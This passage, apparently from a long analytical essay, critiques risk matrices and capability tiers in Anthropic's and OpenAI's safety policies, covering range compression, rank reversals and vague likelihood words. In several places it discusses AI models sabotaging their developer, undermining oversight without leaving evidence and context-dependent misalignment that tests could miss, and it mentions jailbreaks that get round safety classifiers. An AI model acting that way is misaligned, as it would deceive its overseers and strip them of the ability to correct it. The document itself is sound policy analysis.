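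Even when the cut is well placed, the company pays for the package and the public bears the expected harm that remains. At 500, the standard package costs the company 10 and leaves the public with 50 of expected harm, while the strong package costs 55 and leaves 5. Both total 60, but the company saves 45 if it can place the model just below the cut, and testers often can't be sure which side a model is on.

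Older safety ratings create the same temptation. Krisper reports that in car safety, lowering a borderline hazard from grade D, the strictest, to grade C can halve the effort of developing the product. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know how a matrix works may, consciously or not, choose estimates that bring less scrutiny from managers.

Anthropic's policy has required too much protection in one place and safeguards against the wrong danger in another. It at first required stricter safeguards once a model could act autonomously to a certain degree, including by copying itself and adapting to new surroundings. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify ASL-3 protection, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

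The other case is the ASL-3 security standard, which applied to both weapons and automated research. For automated research, Anthropic's main worry was that its own AI systems would carry out sabotage inside the company. Better protection against theft of the weights would help keep an unguarded model away from would-be weapon makers, but it would do little about sabotage, which generally didn't depend on stolen weights. Finer steps on the scale wouldn't have fixed this, because the two dangers differed in kind.

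Both companies leave some room for different treatment within a tier. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed different ASL-3 safeguards for different uses. A generally available system had to pass intensive testing by people trying to defeat its safeguards, while internal use and release to trusted users could rely on access controls and monitoring. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards for each model, so it can ask for more when a model is near the top of its tier. This flexibility makes coarse labels much less of a problem, as long as the people choosing safeguards look beyond the label.

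### Screening and better scales

Defenders of risk matrices can accept that the ratings are coarse and still find the matrices useful. The Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project as a rough sift, so that engineers can study the most important hazards in more detail. Later, the rating can determine how senior a manager must be to accept the risk. A matrix is quick to use and easy to explain to non-specialists, and everyone in a meeting has to rate hazards on the same scales.

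The same guidance says that matrices aren't effective for understanding absolute risk and should not be the only technique for examining complex or high-consequence issues. The defence therefore applies early in a company's process, when a test score shows that a model needs closer study. It is much weaker at release, when the company must decide whether the remaining risk of a disaster is acceptable.

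Matrix designers can also reduce range compression by choosing better scales. Krisper compares ways of dividing a range from 0 to 100 into five categories. With equal steps, the lowest category runs from 0 to 20, so it includes both 0.05 and 15, a value 300 times as large. On a logarithmic scale with upper boundaries at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, the same two values are three categories apart. But 15 and 95 now share the top category. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that logarithmic scales better distinguish hazards whose risks vary widely.

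One matrix reproduced by the Ministry of Defence, from the International Maritime Organization's guidelines, assigns a number to each step of frequency and severity, then adds the two numbers to give the logarithm of the risk. AI companies can't simply borrow this method, because most of their tiers are based on descriptions of ability. "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" has no obvious position on a logarithmic scale unless someone first measures how much that ability increases the number or success of attacks.

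Even with a logarithmic scale, every cell contains a range of risks. The range is hundredfold with tenfold bands on both axes, 25-fold with fivefold bands and fourfold with twofold bands. But covering probabilities from one in a million up to certainty takes six tenfold bands or about 20 twofold ones. With the same number of severity bands, switching from tenfold to twofold bands would increase the matrix from 36 cells to about 400, and filling it in would require much better estimates than most matrix users have.

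Another remedy is to nest the categories, as Taggart and Wilke do, so that the first covers "moderate or worse" and the next "severe or worse". In one of their examples, a service instead treats moderate, severe and extreme weather as separate outcomes and gives no warning for any outcome with a probability below 10%. If each has a 9% chance, the service gives no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. But it does give a warning if there is an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse.

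Capability tiers are already close to nested, since a model that can attack many well-protected systems without help will usually also meet the High threshold. But the example shows why simply adding categories can be a mistake. Dividing a danger into smaller pieces can make each piece look too small to require action. The Ministry of Defence calls this problem "accident splitting", in which analysts define one safety issue as several accidents that each seem less risky.

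### Whether more tiers would help

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, denies that adding categories makes a matrix more accurate or precise. In Wall's example, a simulation gives the full range of possible costs from earthquakes over the next 20 years. Under one set of boundaries, there is about a 33% chance that the cost will be "marginal" and a 66% chance that it will be "serious". Two other sets of boundaries also don't place the risk clearly in one cell. Redrawing the boundaries can't remove the uncertainty because it comes from the earthquakes.

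Wall goes a little too far. Finer categories do preserve more information when the estimates are good, but when they are poor, narrower categories mostly add boundaries that fall within the range of uncertainty. Suppose testers believe a model gives attackers an uplift of between two and 20 percentage points. If each tier spans a factor of two, that range overlaps at least four tiers, and the company still has to choose one.

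The position of the boundaries can matter as much as their number. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, whose work the Journal of Petroleum Technology summarises, changed the width of a matrix's categories step by step and found that, under most scoring methods, small changes in the boundaries could produce large changes in how the risks ranked. The equivalent problem for an AI company would be a model that moves from High to Critical because someone redefined Critical, even though its capabilities had not changed.

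An extra tier is worth having if the company would act differently on either side of the new boundary and its tests are good enough to show which side a model is on. If a company has only two packages of safeguards and a single measure of risk, one well-placed threshold is enough to decide which package to use. That is why OpenAI lost little when it dropped its low and medium levels in 2025.

A lower tier can still be useful if preparation takes a long time. OpenAI gives roughly this reason for its High threshold for self-improvement, since by the time a model reaches High, the company must have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Anthropic likewise suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds before its current one for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same protections. A company would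 start preparing when a model reached one of these tiers, and a modest error in where the tiers were set would do little damage.

Adding a tier above Critical is harder to justify, although range compression is potentially most dangerous there. The new tier would change a decision only if the company could specify stronger safeguards for it or promised to hold back any model that reached it. Otherwise, the company would still have to estimate each Critical model's risk after safeguards, and the new label wouldn't make that easier.

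## Rank reversals: when the lower tier carries the greater risk

In the 2×2 example, most of the matrix's failures were ties, and only about 5% of pairs came out in the wrong order, but that figure assumes hazards are spread evenly across the matrix. With a different mix of hazards, the share can be much higher, and a matrix can order risks wrongly even if nobody multiplies ranks. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an older version of the American military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spill's severity is "negligible" and the large one's is "marginal" or worse. The matrix therefore rates the small spill a medium risk and the large one a high risk, although the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week, compared with ten pounds for the large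 one.

The engineer in this example only looks up two cells in a table. OpenAI's rules for releasing a model also work by lookup, so they can produce the same error even though they involve no arithmetic.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox worked out what a matrix would need to look like to avoid the worst reversals. Eight to Late sets out the three conditions:

- *Weak consistency.* Every hazard with the top rating has a greater expected harm than every hazard with the bottom rating.
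- *Betweenness.* A small rise in probability and impact can't move a hazard straight from the bottom rating to the top one. It has to pass through a rating in between.
- *Consistent colouring.* Hazards with equal expected harm should get the same rating. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for the top and bottom ratings and lets the middle ones overlap with both.

A risk matrix can't fully achieve consistent colouring because its cells are rectangular. Hazards with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher impact needs a lower probability to give the same product. The cells' edges are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

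The same mismatch means that a top-rated cell can never share an edge with a bottom-rated one. Suppose two such cells meet at an impact of 0.5 and both cover probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard just inside the bottom-rated cell, with an impact of 0.49 and a probability of 0.6, has an expected loss of about 0.29. A hazard just inside the top-rated cell, with an impact of 0.51 and a probability of 0.4, is rated higher even though its expected loss is smaller, at about 0.20.

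The top rating also cannot appear in the row for the lowest probabilities or the column for the lowest impacts, because cells there include hazards with almost no expected harm. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three ratings. Betweenness rules out 2×2 matrices.

Together, the three conditions leave designers almost no freedom. The whole bottom row and left-hand column must have the lowest rating, and the next row and column can't contain the highest. A 3×3 matrix with three ratings has only one acceptable colouring, with five low cells, three medium and one high. The 4×4 matrix also has only one, and a 5×5 matrix has two, according to Krisper.

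The American military matrix breaks Cox's conditions, since three of the four cells in its "improbable" row are rated "Medium". Its designers may have had a good reason. The conditions measure risk by expected harm, and a designer who wants engineers to give extra attention to improbable catastrophes will break the conditions on purpose.

The requirement for three ratings is a problem for a gate, which has only two outcomes, release and hold. Residual harm is the harm a model would do without safeguards multiplied by the fraction that gets past them, so a table of capability against safeguards has the same geometry as a table of impact against probability. If "hold" cells border "release" cells, some model that qualifies for release will have greater residual harm than some model that must be held. More precise tests of capability can't prevent this. A third outcome would help. OpenAI's Safety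 Advisory Group has one, because it can decide that a model needs more study, but it must eventually choose between release and hold.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Published matrices rarely meet Cox's conditions. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how petroleum engineers use them. Their search returned 527 papers, and they kept the 68 that were published in 2000 or later, recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one. Removing repeated examples left 30, all of which broke at least one of Cox's conditions.

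Eight of the papers used a matrix that could rate a larger expected loss below a smaller one. In one example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million falls in a yellow cell, for medium risk, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million falls in a red cell, for high risk. The expected loss is $12.5 million in the first case and only $11.25 million in the second.

Thomas and colleagues also found that a ranking can depend on which end of the scale gets the number 1. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave higher numbers to worse outcomes and five gave lower numbers to worse outcomes. The choice looks like a matter of taste, but it changes the result in their example of a drilling operation with three possible accidents:

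| Accident | Probability | Assumed loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The blowout comes last when 6 is the worst rank, because the highest score is then listed first, but it comes first when 1 is the worst rank and the lowest score is listed first. The more common scale puts the three accidents in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses, although two of those losses are nearly equal.

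Multiplying the ranks causes the flip. When two ranks have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The ranks of the blowout (2 and 6) and the loss of well control (3 and 5) both add up to 8, but the blowout's are further apart, so their product is smaller. This places the blowout below the loss of well control on one scale and above it on the other. Adding the ranks would avoid the flip, putting the loss of drilling fluid first in both directions and tying the other two. That order is still wrong by expected loss, but it doesn't depend on the numbering.

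When Bratvold presented the work in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation". The practitioners have a point if a matrix only gets people talking, but their defence is weak if the company then spends its safety budget in the order the matrix ranks the risks, because the blowout would get whatever money was left.

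OpenAI and Anthropic don't multiply their tiers, so any reversal in their policies has to come from the positions of the cells, as it did with the two fuel leaks.

### When worse harms are less likely

Cox's most damaging example concerns hazards whose severity and probability are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe ones tend to be less likely. Take a 2×2 matrix with both scales cut at 0.5, and suppose that every hazard follows the rule

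probability = 0.75 − severity.

No hazard can be in the upper half of both scales, because the two values would then add up to at least 1. The matrix therefore rates every hazard either "low" (both values below 0.5) or "medium" (one value above it). Four examples show what happens:

| Severity | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
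| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

The "low" hazards have severities between 0.25 and 0.5, and their expected losses run from 0.125 to 0.141. Every "medium" hazard has an expected loss below 0.125, so whenever two hazards get different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. Tossing a coin would do better, since it would be right half the time. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, a third of hazards are "low" and two thirds are "medium", so about 44% of pairs get different ratings.

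Negative correlation doesn't always have this effect. It depends on where the hazards lie relative to the cuts. If the rule were probability = 1.25 − severity, with both capped at 1, every hazard would be either "medium" or "high", and every "high" hazard would have a greater expected loss than any "medium" one.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) examined how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on 12 infections from blood transfusions, including HIV, hepatitis and syphilis. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. Yet no infection rated low by the matrix, which had logarithmic scales, had a higher calculated risk than one rated medium. The largest calculated risk among the low-rated infections was 3, compared with 90 for Epstein-Barr virus, which was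 rated medium.

Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after they added four invented infections, generated from a curve fitted to the real data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their calculated risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than that of an infection it rated low. The researchers conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical scope for the real infections. That seems fair, although the real data had few infections in the middle of the range, where the researchers expected problems.

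They also explain why negative correlation is so common. People work hardest to prevent the most serious accidents, so serious accidents become rare. AI companies do this deliberately by requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models, so that a smaller share of harmful requests gets through. A capability policy that works as intended therefore creates the kind of correlation that can make a matrix misleading.

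### How a lower tier can carry more risk

This example compares two models using invented figures. Model A is below a capability threshold, and its developer publishes the weights, so its refusals offer no lasting protection. Model B is above the threshold and available only through its developer's service, with strong safeguards. Both could help with the same kind of attack, and each has 200 would-be attackers.

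| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Lower | Higher |
| Would-be attackers | 200 | 200 |
| Uplift without safeguards | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Share of uplift that gets past safeguards | 100% | 5% |
| Expected extra successful attacks | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Without safeguards, B would be ten times as dangerous as A. But A lets through 20 times as large a share of its uplift, so A has twice the residual risk. The order reverses whenever the safeguards differ by a larger factor than the capabilities do. The two risks would be equal if B's safeguards stopped 90% of its uplift instead of 95%, or if A stayed on its developer's servers with safeguards that stopped half of its uplift.

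The comparison leaves out one disadvantage of A. B's developer can repair its safeguards if someone finds a new way round them, but A's developer can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

A reversal like this leads to the wrong decision only in some cases. Suppose society can tolerate 0.2 expected extra attacks from a model. Both models are acceptable, so it doesn't matter which tier has the greater risk. If the limit is 0.07, the policy allows A's release when A should have been held back.

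The policy can also hold back the safer model and allow the release of the more dangerous one. Suppose it requires safeguards that stop 95% of the uplift, and B's safeguards stop only 92%. B's residual risk is then 0.08, but the policy holds B back and allows A's release with a residual risk of 0.1. No limit on residual risk could justify both decisions, because any limit that lets A through would also let B through.

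OpenAI can ask for stronger safeguards near the top of a tier, which can prevent reversals between two High models. This doesn't help with a pair like A and B, because a model below High doesn't have to meet the High standard.

### Several risks just under the line

Reversals can also happen when a policy checks each danger separately. Suppose a policy stops any model whose expected harm in any one area is above 0.05 in some common unit. One model has an expected harm of 0.04 in each of three areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage by the AI itself. It passes all three checks with a total of 0.12. Another model has an expected harm of 0.06 in cyberattacks and none in the other areas. The policy stops this model, although its total is half as large.

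Lowering the cut doesn't solve the problem. To guarantee that the total over three areas stays below 0.05, the policy would need a cut of about 0.017 in each. It would then stop a model with an expected harm of 0.02 in one area and none elsewhere, even though that total is well within the limit. To rank models correctly, the policy has to add up the harms. Expected harms can be added even when the dangers are connected, as long as nobody counts the same disaster twice.

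Risk categories can't be added together. The international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists this as a limitation of risk matrices, since nobody can say how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one. Capability tiers have the same limitation. If one model falls just short of High in several areas and another reaches High in only one, we can't tell from their tiers whether the first is as dangerous as the second.

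Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the third version of its policy, separately rates the risks from sabotage, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. It finds each risk low or very low. On that basis, Anthropic concludes that its development and release of AI so far pass a cost-benefit test for society. The total risk may well be low too, but a reader can't tell how large it is from four verbal ratings.

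The dangers in that report also affect one another. Anthropic worries about sabotage mainly because it could make a later catastrophe more likely. It explains in a footnote that if AI models made such a catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophes. Adding the risks together requires estimates of this kind, but Anthropic gives this one only as an illustration.

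When a policy checks three areas separately, a model that passes every check can have at most three times the expected harm the policy allows in one area. This error is small compared with that from range compression, which may put models with a thousandfold difference in risk in the same tier. The difference in risk between an open model and a well-protected one can also be much larger than threefold.

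### Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

The same report allows a comparison of two real models. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model under the stronger ASL-3 protections, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable under the weaker ASL-2 ones. Anthropic assessed how each might help individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons.

In one of the tests, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Everyone who used Opus 4 still made errors serious enough to ruin the plan. Anthropic did not repeat this trial for Opus 4.6 and used the older model's result instead.

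Other tests also found a gap. On a set of virology tasks where the threshold for stronger protections was 0.8, Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.635. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Sonnet 4 brought some improvement, but they judged it too small to increase harm.

The protections differ just as clearly. Sonnet 4 relies mainly on training to refuse harmful requests, along with usage rules and channels for reporting problems. Opus 4.6 has these too, plus classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous information. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the protections on many different requests. It also guards Opus 4.6's weights more closely than Sonnet 4's.

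Anthropic concludes that its models under ASL-2, including Sonnet 4, contribute little catastrophic risk because they could give attackers only limited help, "even if fully accessible to them". For its models under ASL-3, including Opus 4.6, its argument relies on the safeguards. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether these models have crossed its threshold for known weapons, but it argues that attackers would need help over weeks or months and that effective, publicly known jailbreaks for the classifiers are rare. It then gives a single rating for the contribution of all its models to this danger, without saying whether Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.6 contributes more.

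A rough calculation shows how Sonnet 4 could carry more residual risk than Opus 4. Suppose real uplift is proportional to the improvement in the plans, which was 17 points for Sonnet 4 (42 − 25) and 38 points for Opus 4 (63 − 25). Anthropic says many publicly known jailbreaks can get round the refusals of most models that lack its classifiers, so suppose also that attackers can use all of Sonnet 4's uplift. For models with classifiers, Anthropic had earlier expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If that means 10–20% of Opus 4's uplift gets through, attackers would get 3.8 to 7.6 points of uplift from Opus 4 and 17 from Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's residual risk would then be roughly two to four and a half times as high.

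This calculation is not good evidence that Sonnet 4 was the more dangerous model. A plan's score isn't its probability of success, and a slightly better plan may be no more useful if one remaining error ruins the attack. If the more capable model's real uplift were more than about ten times Sonnet 4's, it would again carry the greater risk. Attackers might also get past the classifiers in other ways. One life sciences company, for example, can use up to 10,000 exemptions from them. But a jailbreak that works one day in ten may be nearly useless for a project that needs months of steady help, which would make the more capable model safer than the calculation suggests.

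The risk ranking therefore depends on two ratios that nobody has measured well, and the models' protection levels don't determine it. But the ranking doesn't affect the decision to release Sonnet 4 if Anthropic is right that the model would add little risk even if attackers had full access to it.

### Triggering safeguards and ranking models

A company can defend its tiers in general on the same grounds. The tiers don't have to rank models, because a threshold only has to show when a model needs more protection. If the company sets the threshold low enough, any model below it will be tolerable without safeguards, and a reversal can't lead to a bad release. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for a similar rough sift.

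The defence works if the threshold is low enough. With 200 would-be attackers and a limit of 0.07 expected extra attacks, an unprotected model is tolerable only if its uplift is at most 0.00035 (0.07 ÷ 200). Model A's uplift was 0.0005, so it would have exceeded a threshold set at that level.

That threshold is right only for 200 attackers. If their number doubles, the highest tolerable uplift falls to 0.000175, but a threshold that describes an ability does not change. A model that was safe to release without safeguards could therefore become unsafe without being changed. A company that reviewed only the models above its threshold would miss such a model. Anthropic says it watches for changes in the number of potential attackers, among other things, and would consider what they mean for its safeguards.

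This defence can also fail when several risks are just under their thresholds, because each threshold may be low enough for its own area and still allow a total that is too high. A company would need to set the individual thresholds low enough to leave some room below its overall limit, and accept that it would sometimes protect a model that didn't need it.

The defence fails when people use the tiers to compare models. A hospital that wants a model for biology research might choose A over B because A is in the lower tier, and a regulator with few inspectors might send all of them to the developer of B. Vatanpour and colleagues accept using matrices to inform decisions but warn against relying on them alone, and the same caution applies to capability tiers. The companies' 2024 promise in Seoul was about residual risk, so it covers both A and B, and a developer can keep it only by assessing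 how much harm each model would cause despite its safeguards.

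## Likelihood words: what "very low" and "significantly" leave open

A company that has assessed its residual risk also has to report it in a form that other people can judge. Anthropic mostly uses words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". One reader might take this to mean one chance in a million and another one chance in a hundred, and neither would notice that they disagreed. Critics of risk matrices make the same complaint about categories such as "unlikely" and "remote".

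### How people read likelihood words

Much of the evidence comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its likelihood words fixed meanings. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the public reads the words this way. Across 24 countries and 17 languages, people read sentences from the panel's work and estimated the probability each one conveyed.

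Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". In an earlier American study, Budescu and colleagues had found that readers departed from the official meanings even when they could consult the panel's definitions. Putting the numerical range next to the word in the sentence itself worked better, moving readers' estimates towards the official meanings and helping them tell the words apart.

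A company that defined "very low" in a glossary would therefore solve only part of the problem. Some readers will find "very low" more alarming than its writers intended, so the bias doesn't always favour the company.

The UK's National Risk Register has numerical bands for likelihood, but readers can still struggle with them because each band covers probabilities about five times as large as the one below. In the first of their two experiments, Sutherland and colleagues used these bands to describe two imaginary flood risks to 1,426 people. Each person saw an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph. They answered eight basic questions and 18 harder ones, such as which risk's likelihood had fallen the most. When a risk moves from the middle of the 5–25% band to the middle of the 1–5% band, its likelihood falls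 by 12 percentage points. The next step down lowers it by only 2.4, although both are moves of one cell on the grid.

The growing cells helped somewhat compared with text alone. The results also suggested that people might understand a matrix better with the details on its axes instead of in a separate key. This fits what Budescu and colleagues found about putting numbers next to words. Experts also have trouble with uneven scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% could read graphs with logarithmic ones.

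Without numbers, even the order of the words can be unclear. For their impact scale, Sutherland and colleagues borrowed labels from elsewhere in the British government, with "limited" as the mildest category and "minor" next. The 2026 register reverses their order.

### Undefined words in the policies

Anthropic's policy relies on several words of this kind. Its recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Its sabotage threshold depends on what is "plausible". The figures below are illustrations, but each is a defensible reading of the word:

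| Wording | Demanding reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers become "significantly more likely" to succeed | Their chance rises by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1% | Their chance doubles, from 1% to 2% |
| It is "plausible" that a model could carry out disastrous sabotage | A 1% chance, enough that nobody can dismiss it | A chance above 50% |
| A "strong argument" that a disaster will not happen | A 0.1% chance that the argument is wrong | A 10% chance that it is wrong |

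The two readings differ by a factor of 10 for "significantly", at least 50 for "plausible" and 100 for "strong argument". OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is just as open to interpretation.

"Significantly" also leaves open whether the increase is relative or absolute. If an attacker's chance of success rises from one in a million to three in a million, it triples but grows by only two in a million. A rise from 10% to 11% is a relative increase of only a tenth, but the absolute increase is 5,000 times as large.

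Anthropic does attach a number to one such phrase. A footnote in its February report gives a rise of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This figure is relative, so it covers both a rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%.

The range of possible readings widens when a rule combines several vague words. According to the notes *Autonomy Threat Models*, a model crosses the sabotage threshold if, among other things, it is "plausible" that the model could take actions leading to "substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. Suppose one reader takes this to mean a 1% chance of raising the odds by 20%, and another takes it to mean a 50% chance of doubling them. The expected increase in the odds is 0.2% under the first reading and 50% under the second, which is 250 times as much.

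Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have struggled to explain why significant uplift did not count as significant help, and its reading of "significantly" could have decided whether its models crossed the threshold.

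The new wording is easier to test because evaluators can check whether a model does the work of a particular kind of expert. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that it considers only one way a model could help.

### Anthropic's four ratings

When it introduced the third version of its policy, Anthropic said its Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The summary of the first one, in February 2026, gives these overall ratings:

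| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research in key fields | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

None of these ratings comes with a probability. Mowshowitz remarks that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", which leaves the conclusion partly a matter of feel. Just below the table, Anthropic describes all four risks as "low", although it rated three of them "very low". So "low" is sometimes a separate category and sometimes includes "very low".

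A probability also needs a time period. Anthropic's summary doesn't give one, though the British register does. If "very low" meant a 1% chance every three months (the shortest planned interval between reports), the chance would be about 4% over a year and 33% over ten years.

It also matters which risk the rating describes. For each danger, Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. These could differ greatly, but the summary gives each danger only one overall rating.

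Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) show that one label can cover different levels of risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 it was "very low but not negligible", and a reader can't tell whether dropping "fully" meant anything. In April 2026, in an update about its new model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic disclosed that the risk had grown but kept the label "very low", which is another case of range compression.

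### The changes in August

In its next full report, published on August 14, 2026, and covering its models up to July 15, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

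Uncertainty can justify a higher rating. Suppose a company is 90% confident that a risk is one in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really one in 100. The average, weighted by confidence, is about one in 900, or 11 times the company's best guess. Most of that comes from the 10% chance that the best guess is wrong. In February, however, Anthropic rated new weapons "low" and mentioned "substantial uncertainty" separately. Readers need to know whether a rating is a best guess or already includes an allowance for error.

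The August report includes a review of the draft by one of Anthropic's models, which had access to internal discussions. According to this review, the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", and senior people argued on both sides. They may have disagreed about the danger, or only about the word for it. If two people put a risk at one in 1,000, one may call it "low" and the other "very low". Mowshowitz would lean towards a rating of "medium", and it is equally hard to say how far his view of the danger is from Anthropic's.

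Anthropic also raised a risk rating it had already published. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk when it rated the risk from known weapons "very low" in February. It now says the February risk was "low".

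Anthropic's staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they checked. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but sees the gap as a sign that there may be others it doesn't know about. That is a reasonable basis for a higher rating, because a gap can mean the risk was greater than people thought even if nobody exploited it.

The misalignment and weapons ratings both moved up one step. One change followed a specific failure that had lasted eleven months, and the other reflected a broader loss of confidence. Had the ratings been given as probabilities, readers could have compared the sizes of the two changes.

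Changing a rating from "very low" to "low" doesn't trigger any safeguards under Anthropic's policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The ratings still matter because Anthropic's cost-benefit test for its work depends on them. Axios reported that the company had no plan to release its strongest internal model, Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and releasing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits. If a "very low" likelihood of catastrophe means one chance in a million, the expected harm is $100 million and the release looks worthwhile. If it means one in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the benefit, and the release no longer looks worthwhile.

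### Multiplying words

In August, Anthropic set out its reasoning about misalignment more formally. It defined misalignment as a computation that affects or could affect a model's output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find objectionable in certain ways, for example because it is unethical or illegal. It distinguished three kinds: known misalignment, which it already has reason to think exists; unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions so narrow that tests could miss it.

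For each kind, the calculation is

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that is not prevented.

Adding the three results gives the risk from misalignment that arises naturally and leads to disaster in one of the ways Anthropic has listed. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure its parts. Anthropic rates the parts in words:

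| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Prevention of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely to be mitigated" |

Separating the parts is a real improvement over a single overall rating, because outsiders can see which claim they doubt. But words can't be multiplied. Suppose that all three factors in the formula are "low", that "low" means 1% to 10%, and that harm is a fraction of the worst possible catastrophe. The smallest possible product is

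0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The largest is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Two people could agree on every rating and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 1,000.

They would rarely be that far apart if their errors were unrelated, because some factors would be near the top of the range and others near the bottom. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of being between about one in 214,000 and one in 4,700, which is still a 46-fold range.

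Here, though, the errors may well be related. Much of Anthropic's argument assumes that its models can't do much to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Misalignment would then be more likely, and the company would be less likely to stop it in time. Several factors would be too low at once, so the total risk could be much higher than the figure calculated by assuming the factors are independent.

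The same assumption affects how the supporting arguments combine. Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" from four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest it is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately corrupted training and an examination of how the current models were trained each suggest it is "somewhat unlikely".

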